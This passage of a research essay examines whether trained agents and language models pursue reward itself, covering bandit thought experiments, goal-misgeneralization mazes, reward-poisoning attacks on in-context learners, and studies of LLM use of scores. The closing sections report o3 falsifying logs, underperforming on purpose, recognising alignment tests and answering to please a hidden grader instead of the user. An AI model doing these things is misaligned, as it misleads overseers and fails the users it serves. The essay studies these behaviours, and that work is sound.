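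Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, defended a weaker version of Turner's claim, in which agents will not necessarily try to maximize reward. After a few early successes, an agent might come to like the task, the reward, or both. If it likes the task and understands its situation, it may avoid the experiences that would teach it to like reward. Other training pressures, such as penalties that keep the weights small, can outweigh a slight advantage in reward. Christiano replied that unless the task and the reward matched almost perfectly in practice, incomplete exploration would not leave an agent pursuing the task.

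The disagreement is therefore partly about how often the reward fails to match the task during training, and whether the agent can detect the mismatch. The comparison with evolution is weaker for meta-RL agents than for standard agents, because a meta-RL agent receives its reward as a number at every step. People could not perceive their genetic fitness, so a desire based on perceiving it could not evolve.

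### Model-free and model-based

Turner's restriction depends on the distinction between model-based and model-free learners. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, define a model-based learner as one that learns to predict the specific consequences of its actions and uses these predictions to plan. A model-free learner directly learns how good each action has been, from the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it got. Planning takes time and computation, but it lets the learner use new information about its surroundings immediately. A model-free learner acts quickly but discards information about what its actions led to. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) mentions "plan-until-habit", a mixture of the two, as one proposed account of human behaviour.

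The traditional test for planning in animals is outcome devaluation. A rat learns that two levers deliver different flavours of pellet. The experimenter then makes one flavour unpleasant in a setting without the levers, for instance by pairing it with illness, and later lets the rat press the levers without delivering any pellets. A rat that predicts each lever's outcome avoids the lever for the unpleasant flavour, while one that has stored only how rewarding each lever was presses both equally.

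"Model-free" can describe either the algorithm that trains a network or the way the trained network chooses its actions. REINFORCE is model-free because it makes no predictions about the environment, but a network trained by it may still plan. Branwen's reply relies on this distinction.

There is direct evidence that model-free training can produce an agent that plans, even though the training algorithm does not. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network trained to play Sokoban. They decoded planning-relevant concepts from its internal activity, followed how plans formed there, and found that altering the plans changed the network's behaviour accordingly. The plans appeared in training at the same stage as the ability to benefit from extra thinking time. The planning procedure resembles a search that works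 from both ends of the problem at once. Because solving the puzzle also earns the reward in Sokoban, the plans could aim at either.

### Branwen's swapped arms

Branwen's example is a two-armed bandit in which only the left arm gives reward. REINFORCE trains a network that receives no input and outputs a choice, and it learns to pull the left arm. Training then stops and the arms swap, so that only the right arm gives reward. The network keeps pulling left. If training resumes, the network first has to undo what it learned, and it relearns just as slowly after every later swap. Branwen accepts that reward is not the optimization target of this network.

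A recurrent network trained by the same method, but with its past rewards as input, adapts to a swap while its weights stay frozen. It pulls the wrong arm a few times, gets no reward, and abruptly switches to the other arm. In Branwen's description, the network has learned a Bayesian model of its environment, including the small probability that the arms have just swapped, and chooses the actions that maximize reward under that model. On this account, REINFORCE has produced a model-based algorithm for which reward is the target.

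Branwen concludes from this that a training algorithm that does not optimize reward may still produce agents that do. Evolution, for example, does not plan, but it produced people who look ahead in a game of Go because they want to win. Planning can also give rise to behavior that involves no planning, since once a planner has found a good solution, it is often worth replacing the planning with a habit that takes less computation.

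The example works only if the recurrent network's training included swaps or something like them. If the left arm had given the reward in every training trial, nothing in training would have led the network to use its memory.

Wang and colleagues tested a similar case with two arms that gave reward with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. The value of $p$ changed during each 100-pull trial, quickly in some trials and slowly in others. With its weights frozen, the network did better than Thompson sampling and a simple learning rule with the best fixed learning rate. In earlier experiments, where the probabilities stayed fixed during each trial, the network did no better than chance when they removed reward from its input, even though it was still trained with reward.

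### How many misses it should take

A noisy version of Branwen's example shows what the ideal agent would do. At any time one arm pays on 80% of pulls and the other on 20%, and before each pull there is a 2% chance that they swap. Let $b$ be the agent's belief, just before a pull, that the arm it is using is the good one. After a miss, Bayes' rule gives

$$b' = \frac{0.2\,b}{0.2\,b + 0.8\,(1-b)},$$

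and allowing for a possible swap before the next pull gives $0.98\,b' + 0.02\,(1-b')$. After a payout, 0.8 and 0.2 change places in the formula.

If the agent is certain that it has just used the good arm, then before the next pull it believes with probability 0.98 that this arm is still the good one, because of the possible swap.

| Misses in a row | Belief that the current arm is good, before the next pull |
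|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.38 |

The agent should therefore change arms after three misses in a row, which a good arm produces less than 1% of the time and a bad arm about half the time. If swaps were rarer, with a chance of 0.001 per pull, the agent should wait for five misses, the number Branwen used as an illustration.

The ideal agent can act this way without looking ahead. Exactly one arm is good at any time, so a miss on one arm is as informative as a payout on the other, and the agent learns the same amount whichever arm it pulls. Unlike in the earlier example with the safe and risky arms, it never has to give up reward for information. The best policy is to pull the arm that is currently more likely to be good. Fast switching with frozen weights is therefore a sign that the network uses evidence, but in this example it does not indicate planning.

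### Whether a simple rule would do the same

The rule "change arms after three misses in a row" uses no belief or model, but after a swap it produces the same switch as the ideal agent. The two behave differently after more complicated histories. If the ideal agent starts out certain of its arm and then gets two misses, a payout and two more misses, its belief in that arm falls to about 0.33 and it should switch. The rule keeps the same arm, because there have been only two misses since the last payout. Right after changing arms, the ideal agent is only 62% confident in the new one, so it should switch back after a single miss, while the rule still requires three.

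A slightly better rule removes both differences. It keeps a tally of confidence between 1 and 3, adds one after a payout and subtracts one after a miss. When the tally would reach 0, it changes arms and starts again at 1. The long-run average payout per pull shows how little a more sophisticated agent could add:

| Policy | Average per pull |
|---|---|
| Always the same arm | 0.500 |
| Change after every miss | 0.673 |
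| Change after three misses in a row | 0.738 |
| Tally from 1 to 3 | 0.745 |
| Told after each pull which arm was good | 0.788 |

No agent can beat the last figure, because none can predict the next swap. An engineer who knew only that a network earned 0.745 could not tell whether it kept a full belief or a three-step tally. Branwen acknowledges a version of this point, noting that a one-line rule could replace the network once training has found the solution. But if such a rule would do, the example no longer shows that the inner procedure is model-based.

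Neuroscientists met the same problem in the two-step task described earlier. Akam and colleagues simulated a version in which each action leads to its usual second stage 80% of the time, and the two second stages give rewards with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which swap from time to time. A planner that knew the transitions earned a reward on 64.9% of rounds and a simple model-free learner on 59.4%. They also built an agent that treated the last result as a cue and learned fixed responses to it, such as "after a reward in stage *a*, choose action A". Another agent estimated which stage was currently better and had a fixed response to each estimate. Neither agent planned, but both outperformed ordinary model-free learners, and standard analyses of their choices would have classified them as planners.

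Wang and colleagues' recurrent network also made choices like a planner's in this task, but, citing Akam and colleagues, they suspected that it was a model-free system with a suitable representation of the situation. They also thought that training on more diverse tasks could produce more explicit planning, because fixed responses are harder to store for many situations. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban network is better evidence for this than any bandit task could provide.

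The recurrent network in the swapped-arm example fails Branwen's own test for model-based behaviour. A person who hears that the cheese has moved can go straight to its new location, but a mouse has to make a few fruitless trips first. Like the mouse, the network needs several misses before it switches arms. Branwen adds that if the network's input showed which arm was giving rewards, it would learn to use that information and switch without a miss. That is true, but a network that had learned only to "pull the arm with the light" would do the same.

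### Whether following reward shows valuing it

Even if a later experiment showed that a network like Branwen's does plan, it would be unclear what the plans were for, because the arms offer only reward. Turner's definition requires a choice between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward, and that choice does not exist when the task is to collect reward.

One can create the choice by adding something other than reward for the network to pursue. Suppose each successful pull releases a food pellet and displays a 1 on a screen that the network reads, and training rewards the network for each pellet. The pellets and the display always agree during training. An engineer then rewires the machine so that one arm always displays a 1 and releases nothing, while the other always releases a pellet and displays a 0. If the network sees only the screen, it will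 probably settle on the arm that displays a 1. It has then chosen reward without task completion, but because its evidence is wrong, this choice doesn't show what it would prefer if it knew which arm released the pellets.

The choice is informative only if the network can see the pellets as well as the screen. But in that case training gave it no reason to prefer either one, because following either earned the same reward. Which one it follows will depend on details such as which signal was easier to learn from. Even if it prefers the screen, it might value the 1s themselves, or it might treat the screen as the more reliable sign of a pellet. To distinguish these explanations, the test would have to include situations in which the network has learned that the screen can be wrong.

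Branwen's claim that the network maximizes reward accurately describes its behaviour on the training distribution, where a well-trained network gets close to the highest expected return. The claim is equally true there of a network that values reward, one that values pellets, and one that follows a tally and has no goals in any interesting sense. These networks behave differently only in situations where getting reward and doing the task require different actions.

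### What counts as maximizing reward

Turner replied to Branwen that the essay had analysed only the model-free case, but that its lesson was more general. He agreed that a system optimizes reward if most of its power comes from an explicit search for actions with high reward, as when a program works through possible continuations of a game and scores each by its final result. He did not think this description fits AlphaZero, which learned to play Go by combining such a search with a network's estimates of who will win. Branwen thought it did, because the search ends in positions that a built-in rule scores as won or lost.

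Their disagreement is partly about what counts as optimizing reward. AlphaZero's search mostly compares learned estimates of the final result, because it can follow few lines of play to the end of the game. If pursuing an estimate of reward counts, then AlphaZero optimizes reward, and the inner procedure of a recurrent network might too. Under a stricter usage that excludes estimates, almost no practical system would qualify, because agents rarely know their future rewards exactly. That usage would settle the dispute in Turner's favour but make his claim less interesting.

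The 2023 restriction limits the essay to model-free training algorithms, but these algorithms can produce agents that plan. Branwen's objection therefore succeeds if the restriction is read as excluding such agents. Turner's central point still holds, because neither planning nor sensitivity to observed reward makes reward an agent's ultimate goal. Turner has since distinguished this claim from "reward hacking", in which language models exploit flaws in how people check their work.

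Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "RL agent", which can mean an agent trained by reinforcement learning or an agent that tries to maximize reward, as AIXI does by definition. Evan Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019) proposes changing the reward an agent observes after training. In the comments, one reader suggested calling the first kind of agent an "RL-trained agent" and the second a "reward-maximizer". Hubinger replied that he had always used "RL agent" in the first sense and found the second confusing. The reader answered that the term originally meant an agent designed to solve a reinforcement learning problem, and that many descriptions of such agents still say their goal is to maximize reward.

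Separate terms let the reader state a hypothesis that the old phrase obscured: an RL-trained agent seems less likely to become a reward-maximizer if it has no direct access to its rewards during training. This is plausible, since an agent that never observes its reward has fewer ways to learn to care about it. By the same reasoning, meta-RL agents that receive their reward at every step are more likely than standard agents to become reward-maximizers. How much more likely depends on what else they can observe, and on whether pursuing the reward itself ever earned more reward in training than pursuing the task.

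## Tests of which reward an agent follows

Two agents that behave alike in training may behave differently when the reward they see changes. In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger proposed training an agent with the previous step's reward in its input, then changing that reward after training and measuring how much the agent keeps following the old reward and how much it switches to the new one. He recommended a recurrent network or a transformer so that the agent can track its return over many steps.

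### Stored goals and goals read from the environment

Suppose a robot in training always earns reward for reaching cheese in a maze, and a screen shows it each reward. It may have learned to go to the cheese, a goal stored in its weights, or to go wherever the screen shows a high number, a goal it reads from its environment. To find out which, the experimenter changes the screen after training so that it shows 1 at one corner and 0 at the cheese.

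In a comment on the proposal, Hubinger wrote that an agent with a purely stored goal should either keep earning the old reward or do badly on both the old and new rewards. An agent that purely reads its goal should do well on the new reward and badly on the old one. Doing badly on both is hard to interpret, because the changed display may simply have confused the agent. A lack of exploration can also look like a stored goal. A robot that reads its goal could see a 0 at the cheese and still never try the corner, so the experimenter would have to start some episodes in the corner.

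Hubinger distinguished two ways an agent might read a goal. It might form a concept such as "what humans value" and come to pursue whatever the concept refers to, or it might pursue the same thing only as a means of keeping training from replacing it. Both agents act on what they read, so testing for that alone would not distinguish them.

The proposal includes two other agents for comparison, one that never sees its reward and one that sees the reward for each available action in advance, so it only has to pick the largest. The experimenter could also add noise to the displayed reward or pass it through a random neural network. An agent trained this way would first have to learn what the signals mean.

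If an agent can infer its task only from rewards, its training tasks largely determine the test's result. Suppose that in the two-armed example, the display swaps the risky arm's rewards after training, showing 0 for 1 and 1 for 0. The Bayes-optimal agent still tries the risky arm first. If the actual reward is 1, it sees a 0 and switches to the other arm, but if the actual reward is 0, it sees a 1 and stays with the risky arm for all ten pulls.

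| Agent | Real reward, honest display | Real reward, reversed display | Displayed reward, reversed display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 6.78 | 1.92 | 8.62 |
| Always the safe arm | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The Bayes-optimal agent follows the new reward almost perfectly, but this does not show that it values reward, because the display was its only evidence about the risky arm. The cheese maze is a better test because the agent could have learned either goal.

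The right response also depends on why the display changed. The agent should follow the display if the reward has really changed, but not if someone has tampered with the display, and it cannot tell these cases apart without other evidence. Run and Ding list a changed reward among the things an in-context learner has to notice, and they list poisoned context, in which the history is misleading, as an open problem.

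### False rewards for an agent trained to adapt

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) ran a test much like Hubinger's on DPT, the transformer that learns to predict the best action from a record of actions and rewards. The tasks were five-armed bandits with average payouts between 0 and 1, and each trial had 500 pulls. On a random 40% of pulls, an attacker changed the reward that DPT saw by adding a positive or negative number that depended on the arm. The attacker had used reinforcement learning to find the numbers, within a size limit, that would most reduce DPT's real reward.

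The table shows how much real reward each agent lost compared with always pulling the best arm. Choosing arms at random would lose about 167.

| Agent | Honest rewards | Random changes | Changes aimed at that agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| DPT after training against attackers | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

DPT followed the false rewards enough to lose five times as much as before. It still did much better than chance, because 60% of the rewards were true. It could not have stored a goal such as "pull the third arm", because the best arm varied between tasks.

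The last row shows that further training can change which reward the same network follows. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained DPT and a group of attackers together. DPT saw the altered rewards, but its training target was always the arm that was best under the original rewards. If an arm gives an average reward of 0.8 and the attacker subtracts 1 on 40% of pulls, the displayed average is only 0.4, but the rewards fall into two groups, around 0.8 and around −0.2. No arm in these tasks has an average below 0, so an agent that has learned how attackers behave can discount the lower group. Sasnauskas and colleagues likewise suggest that the agent's prior over tasks makes implausible changes ineffective.

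This defence was narrow. The agent lost 88.1 against a new type of attacker that adapted its changes to the agent's past choices, and 37.1 after training against attackers of that type. Both versions of DPT use displayed reward as evidence about which arm is best, but they give it different weight.

The experiment differs from Hubinger's proposal in two ways. Most rewards remained accurate, and DPT is a transformer trained by prediction rather than a recurrent network trained on returns. For recurrent agents, there is evidence from a simpler test, in which the reward is removed. This reduced the bandit network of Wang and colleagues to chance. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar test on MetaSTAR, an agent that trains on recorded data. In a navigation task with sparse rewards,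 removing the previous reward made little difference when MetaSTAR received recorded experience of the new task, but MetaSTAR adapted much less well without it when it had to gather its own experience. Most rewards in this task are zero, but the nonzero ones still carry information about the goal.

### Agents that never see their reward

In *What is inner alignment?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes agents that never observe their training reward. In what Leike calls a rewardless bandit, each pull returns a list of numbers $o$, and the hidden training reward is

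$$r = f(o),$$

where the function $f$ is the same in every task. The agent has to learn from many tasks which observations stand for high reward. In a new task, it can then try the arms, look at what each one returns and settle on the best.

Such an agent stores part of its goal in its weights, as an approximation of $f$, and learns the rest during each trial by finding out which arm gives the observations it has learned to favour. An agent that observes its reward also has to store the fact that larger numbers are better.

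The approximation may fail on observations unlike those in training. Suppose $o$ is a single number and $f(o) = o(2-o)$. In training, $o$ is always between 0 and 1, where a larger number means more reward, so a network that learns "larger is better" chooses perfectly. If a later task offers one arm that returns $o = 0.9$ and another that returns $o = 2.5$, the agent still explores and compares the arms competently, but it picks the second because its number is larger. The first arm's reward is 0.99 and the second's is −1.25.

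Leike uses this case to define inner misalignment, which occurs when the reward function an agent implicitly represents does not match the desired one on the tasks it faces after training. The definition also applies outside bandit problems. A language model that learned to play board games from written rules might misread the rules of an unfamiliar game, then plan well for the wrong goal. An agent can also cause the change in tasks itself. If the same model drives away some of its users with toxic language, those who remain may choose different games with winning conditions it misunderstands.

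Leike proposes detecting such changes and retraining the agent with a reward function that people trust on the new tasks. In high-stakes settings, Leike adds, the agent must explore safely until it is retrained.

### The maze agent that followed colour

Leike's main empirical example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent in this experiment learned to walk through randomly generated mazes to a yellow diagonal line. It was then put to a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, which separated the colour of its old goal from the shape. It usually went to the yellow gem, in 89% of 102 trials. This figure leaves out mazes where the only way to the gem led through the red line. (Leike's retelling has different objects, a yellow gem in training and then a yellow star and a red gem, but the preference for colour is the same.)

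The agent could still find its way through new mazes, so it had kept its skills. It also had not made a mistake by the standard of its training, where yellow things and diagonal lines earned exactly the same reward. A similar ambiguity arose when the goal was a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner during training, because the agent could learn to seek either the cheese or the corner.

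*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that choosing the gem is a failure only if the designer meant the goal to be a line. This follow-up used small mazes without dead ends and measured agents' preferences and abilities separately. Both measures are necessary because even a randomly moving agent usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out.

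*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mazes that contain objects in three colours and four shapes. Some mazes also contain a distractor that gives no reward. A designer can use distractors to make the goal less ambiguous. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring, an agent that follows colour alone will often waste time on the ring, so training will push it to notice shape.

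The maze agent had a stored goal because the rewarded object was the same in every training maze. Letting it observe its reward would not have helped within an episode, since the reward arrives only when the agent reaches the object and the episode ends. A meta-RL agent with several episodes in the same maze could try the gem, see that it gives no reward, and go to the line in the next episode. But it would learn to do this only if the rewarded object varied between training tasks.

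### Reversed scores in language models' inputs

A language model usually has a written description of its task, so it may have less need to infer its goal from rewards. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models use rewards at all. The researchers put a model's earlier attempts at a task into its input, each with its score. In some runs they reversed the scores, so the best attempt appeared to be the worst. In others they used random scores or left the scores out.

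The first experiment used the open model Qwen-3.5-9B on 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain short programming problems, and the score is the share of automatic tests a program passes. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments. The model made 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each science task, and its earlier attempts accumulated in memory.

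The model did clearly better when it saw earlier attempts with their true scores than when it saw no earlier attempts. It did about as well when the scores were random or left out. With reversed scores, it still did much better than with no earlier attempts, and on the programming problems it did only slightly worse than with true scores. Instructions to explore, to exploit or to reason about the scores did not change this pattern.

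These results do not rule out a modest benefit from true scores. On HumanEval+, performance averaged 3.7 percentage points higher with true scores than with missing ones (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 13.0). On MBPP+, the difference was 1.4 points (−6.4 to 9.1). Kwon and colleagues therefore treat the conditions as indistinguishable rather than proven equal. Reversing the scores did lower performance in ScienceWorld when the researchers replaced the numbers with words such as "failure" and "partial success".

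### What the count of 14 measures

In the first experiment, the scores could influence which attempts later entered the memory. To prevent this, the second experiment showed the model the same five attempts at each problem in every condition and varied only the scores. Kwon and colleagues tested six models on 30 problems from each programming benchmark, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs. Three models were open (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-3.5-9B) and three were proprietary (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite).

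If a model relied entirely on the scores, reversing them would greatly lower its success rate. Suppose each of the five attempts has an even chance of being correct. With true scores, a model that copied the highest-scoring attempt would succeed whenever at least one attempt was correct, which is 97% of the time. With reversed scores, it would succeed only when all five were correct, which is 3% of the time.

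Kwon and colleagues sorted the 360 pairs into three groups:

| Group | Rule | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | True scores gave no better result than having no memory | 213 |
| Reward-agnostic | True scores beat having no memory, but random or reversed scores did at least as well | 133 |
| Reward-sensitive | True scores beat having no memory, random scores and reversed scores | 14 |

Ties lower the figure of 14 and noise can raise it, so it is only a rough count of the cases in which reward mattered. A pair is classed as reward-agnostic if the result with true scores ties with either altered condition. This includes pairs in which the model solves the problem every time in all three conditions, where true scores could not have helped. The scores also give no information about which attempt to copy when all five did equally well.

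Noise can make a pair pass or fail the rule, because each result averages only 15 answers, five in each of three runs, and the rule does not require a statistically significant difference. A small but real benefit can be missed if one of the altered conditions does well by chance. But if the scores had no effect and ties never happened, true scores would give the best result by chance in at least a third of the 147 improved pairs, or about 49. The actual count was only 14, so ties were probably common.

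Even if the scores had no effect, the rule could label anywhere from 5% to more than a third of improved pairs as reward-sensitive, depending on how easy the problems are. For example, if every answer had a 98% chance of success regardless of the scores, true scores would strictly beat both altered conditions only about 5% of the time. The observed share is just under 10%. When Kwon and colleagues applied the rule to the first experiment, the share on MBPP+ was about half. The count of 14 is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the average differences between conditions are more informative.

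### Copying earlier attempts

In a third experiment, Kwon and colleagues measured the effect of the scores more directly. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier attempts, sampled 500 new answers in each condition, and checked how often the model reproduced its best or worst earlier attempt.

| Scores shown | Copies of the best attempt | Copies of the worst attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 3.1% |
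| True | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Reversed for that attempt | 1.6% | 3.0% |

All the changes are in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict, so the scores do affect the model's answers. But moving the best attempt to the end of the list increased how often the model copied it from 3.0% to 13.2%, a far larger effect than any change of score had. Marking every attempt as a failure reduced copying only slightly. The share of answers that matched any of the ten attempts fell from 30.5% to about 27%, compared with 16.3% when the model was shown no attempts.

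Kwon and colleagues measured the effects of showing an attempt and its score by how much more probable the attempt becomes when it is in the memory. Comparing a false score with no score, they put the effect of the score at no more than 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. For the worst attempt, the difference between a true and a false score is 27% of the effect of showing the attempt.

Attempts with their lines shuffled, or with lines from two programs mixed together, helped as much as intact ones, although most of the mixtures would not run. This makes it less likely that the model ignores false scores because it can judge the programs for itself. Attempts at a different problem were much less useful. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models treat earlier attempts as examples of what an answer looks like. Research on ordinary in-context learning had similarly found that examples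 helped even when their labels were random.

### Experiments in which reward mattered

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024). Their models sorted short texts into categories, such as 77 kinds of question that customers ask a bank, and were told after each answer only whether it was right. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the bank questions rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. When Monea and colleagues removed or reversed the feedback, the models hardly improved.

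Part of this learning took place outside the model. In the two successful methods, a program used the rewards to keep only correct answers in the model's input, so the model could learn from these examples without reading any reward. The simplest method failed to learn when the input contained all earlier answers with their feedback. A method that showed a random tenth of earlier answers still learned something when these included mistakes, which suggests that the models can make some use of negative feedback.

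The results with meaningless category names are harder to explain as imitation of familiar answers. Monea and colleagues replaced each name with an arbitrary one, such as the word "label" and a number, so that only the feedback could show which name belonged to which kind of text. On a benchmark with 150 categories, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.8% to 27.6%. Without rewards, accuracy did not improve. The information had to come from the rewards, whether the model read them or a program used them to select examples.

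Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reward Is Enough* that language models maximise reward in context. They gave GPT-4.1 its earlier attempts with numerical scores and alternately told it to try something new and to improve on the best attempt. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the model solved 90% of problems within 50 attempts, compared with 49% when picking the best of 50 independent attempts. GPT-4.1 scored the attempts itself, so this gain required no outside information about which attempts were correct.

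Performance fell when Song and colleagues set all the scores to zero. But zeros differ from missing scores because they indicate that every attempt failed. In another condition, Song and colleagues removed the scores but also told the model only to explore. They did not reverse the scores. Their results therefore separate the value of the reward from the effect of a changed prompt less clearly than those of Kwon and colleagues. The two groups disagree about ScienceWorld, which they used with different models and prompts.

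Another of their tests depends more on outside information. The model had to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, and its score measured the overlap with the real abstract. The model kept improving over 200 attempts, while methods that relied on repeated sampling or written self-criticism soon stopped improving. A later paper, *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), also reports large gains from rewards in context. Its method combines those rewards with written feedback and majority votes, so the results do not isolate the effect of reward.

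### Reward signals inside language models

Song and colleagues also tested whether attention tracks reward in Qwen3-32B's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier text influences the next word. They gave each earlier response a score of 1 or 10 and measured how much attention each head paid to it. Attention correlated with the score in 29% of the 2,048 heads examined, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Some heads attended more to successes and others to failures. But better responses may also differ from worse ones in wording or position in the input, and the heads could be responding to those differences instead of the scores. Reversing the scores while keeping the responses fixed would separate the two explanations.

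A different kind of signal concerns the model's own progress. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of neurons that encode reward prediction errors, and calls them dopamine neurons after the brain cells that are thought to do the same. To find them, the researchers divided a model's solution to a problem into paragraphs. From the end of each paragraph they let the model finish the solution many times, and they used the share of correct answers as the value $\hat V(s_t)$ of that point. The prediction error for paragraph $t$ is

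$$\delta_t = \gamma \hat V(s_t) - \hat V(s_{t-1}).$$

If the model's chance of reaching the right answer rises from 40% before a paragraph to 80% after it, the error is 0.4 with $\gamma = 1$. A small model called a probe then learned to predict these errors from the network's activity.

The reward here is a correct final answer, and no score appears in the model's input. The neurons are therefore evidence that a language model represents how likely it is to succeed, which is a form of predicting reward, but not that it would follow a score it was shown. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) also reports learning signals based on prediction errors. Such signals are compatible with the results of Kwon and colleagues, because a model can track its own progress and still make little use of the scores attached to earlier attempts.

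### Whether training to adapt explains the difference

Agents trained to adapt depend heavily on observed reward. Without it, the recurrent bandit network chose at random and MetaSTAR adapted less well, and false rewards misled DPT. The models that Kwon and colleagues tested barely responded to the same kinds of change. This may be because the outer loop of meta-RL strengthens the use of past rewards, since agents that use them get more reward, whereas training to predict text strengthens it less. Kwon and colleagues warn that models trained for in-context reinforcement learning may behave differently. They also did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters, and Monea and colleagues found that larger models learned better from feedback.

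The tasks also differ. In a bandit, reward is the only evidence about which arm is best, whereas a programming problem states what the program should do, and a model trained on a lot of code has already learned what solutions look like. Monea and colleagues' models had no special training for in-context reinforcement learning, yet when the labels were meaningless, their progress depended entirely on reward. So training cannot be the whole explanation, and how much information an agent has without the reward must also matter.

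But the tasks cannot explain everything either. When some of the five attempts at a programming problem had passed the tests and others had failed, the model could have used the scores to choose which attempt to copy, but it mostly did not. An agent trained on many such problems would probably have learned to use the scores.

A direct test would train a copy of a language model over several attempts per task, as LaMer does, with scores in its input. The experimenter would then reverse the scores for both the original model and the copy on the same new problems. If only the copy got worse, training to adapt would explain its dependence on reward. This would show that the copy relies on the scores, but not that it values them. Its beliefs about how people grade its work could also affect its choices.

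## Language models that reason about what is rewarded

A language model usually sees no score while it works on a training task. A grader, such as a set of automatic tests or another model with a scoring guide, scores the finished output, and the training algorithm uses the score to update the weights. But the model can find clues to what the grader checks in the request, the files it can open and its general knowledge of how companies train such models. Some models have begun to reason about these clues, and recent experiments have tested whether they act on their conclusions.

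### A hidden grader as part of the task

In the terms of meta-RL, the grader is a hidden part of the task because it determines the reward function. Let $x$ be the model's input and $g$ a possible grader, which gives the response $a$ a reward of $R_g(x,a)$. The response with the highest expected reward is

$$a^\star = \arg\max_a \sum_g P(g \mid x)\, R_g(x,a).$$

Guessing what the grader rewards increases a model's reward only if the reward sometimes fails to match the task, as it did for the trash robot whose supervisor could not see under the rug. If 10% of the programming tasks in training have a faulty test that only an incorrect program can pass, a model that always writes the correct program receives an average reward of 0.9, while one that writes incorrect programs only for the faulty tests receives 1.

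Two arguments in the literature support part of this comparison with meta-RL. Conjecture argued that training on varied tasks tends to produce agents that adapt to hidden features of each task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many environments, so more reinforcement learning should make models more likely to discover this strategy. Neither argument establishes that a language model keeps a belief over possible graders and updates it by Bayes' rule, so that part of the comparison is only an analogy.

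The analogy is also loose because a bandit agent learns about its task from rewards it has observed, whereas a language model has to guess from text what its grader rewards, before it receives any reward. In this it is more like the DREAM agent, which read a sign to find out which object to fetch. A model can therefore act on that guess even if, as Kwon and colleagues found, it makes little use of the scores attached to earlier attempts.

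### Reasoning about grading during o3's training

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. For example, a model is metagaming if it reasons about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer when the request doesn't mention any, even if its guess is wrong.

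Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it acts. They compared copies of the model saved at different points during a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capability and came before any safety training. Metagaming increased during this stage, both on alignment tests and on difficult engineering tasks. The share of alignment-test samples in which the model recognised that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment tasks.

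Longer reasoning does not explain the increase in metagaming. In the Log Falsification test, where the model is under pressure to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. In another test, the increase depended on incentives. Reasoning about the evaluation became much more common over the course of training when the model learned that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment, but not when a score below the threshold would block it. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader increasingly often.

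Safety training had mixed effects. The table compares the last checkpoint of the capability stage with the released o3. A misaligned action is one that goes against what the developers intend, such as falsifying a record.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1%, 58.3% | not reported |
| Log Falsification | 54.9%, 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |
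| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5%, 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the drop in Log Falsification means that o3 learned to be honest for the intended reasons or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. They also found metagaming in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, but in only about 0.03% of the model's turns.

Models can also be aware of a grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

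### A hint about the reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple test of whether o3 acts on such reasoning. The user asks for a number of one kind, such as an odd number, while stray metadata indicates that a grader rewards the other kind. In one example, a late checkpoint reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

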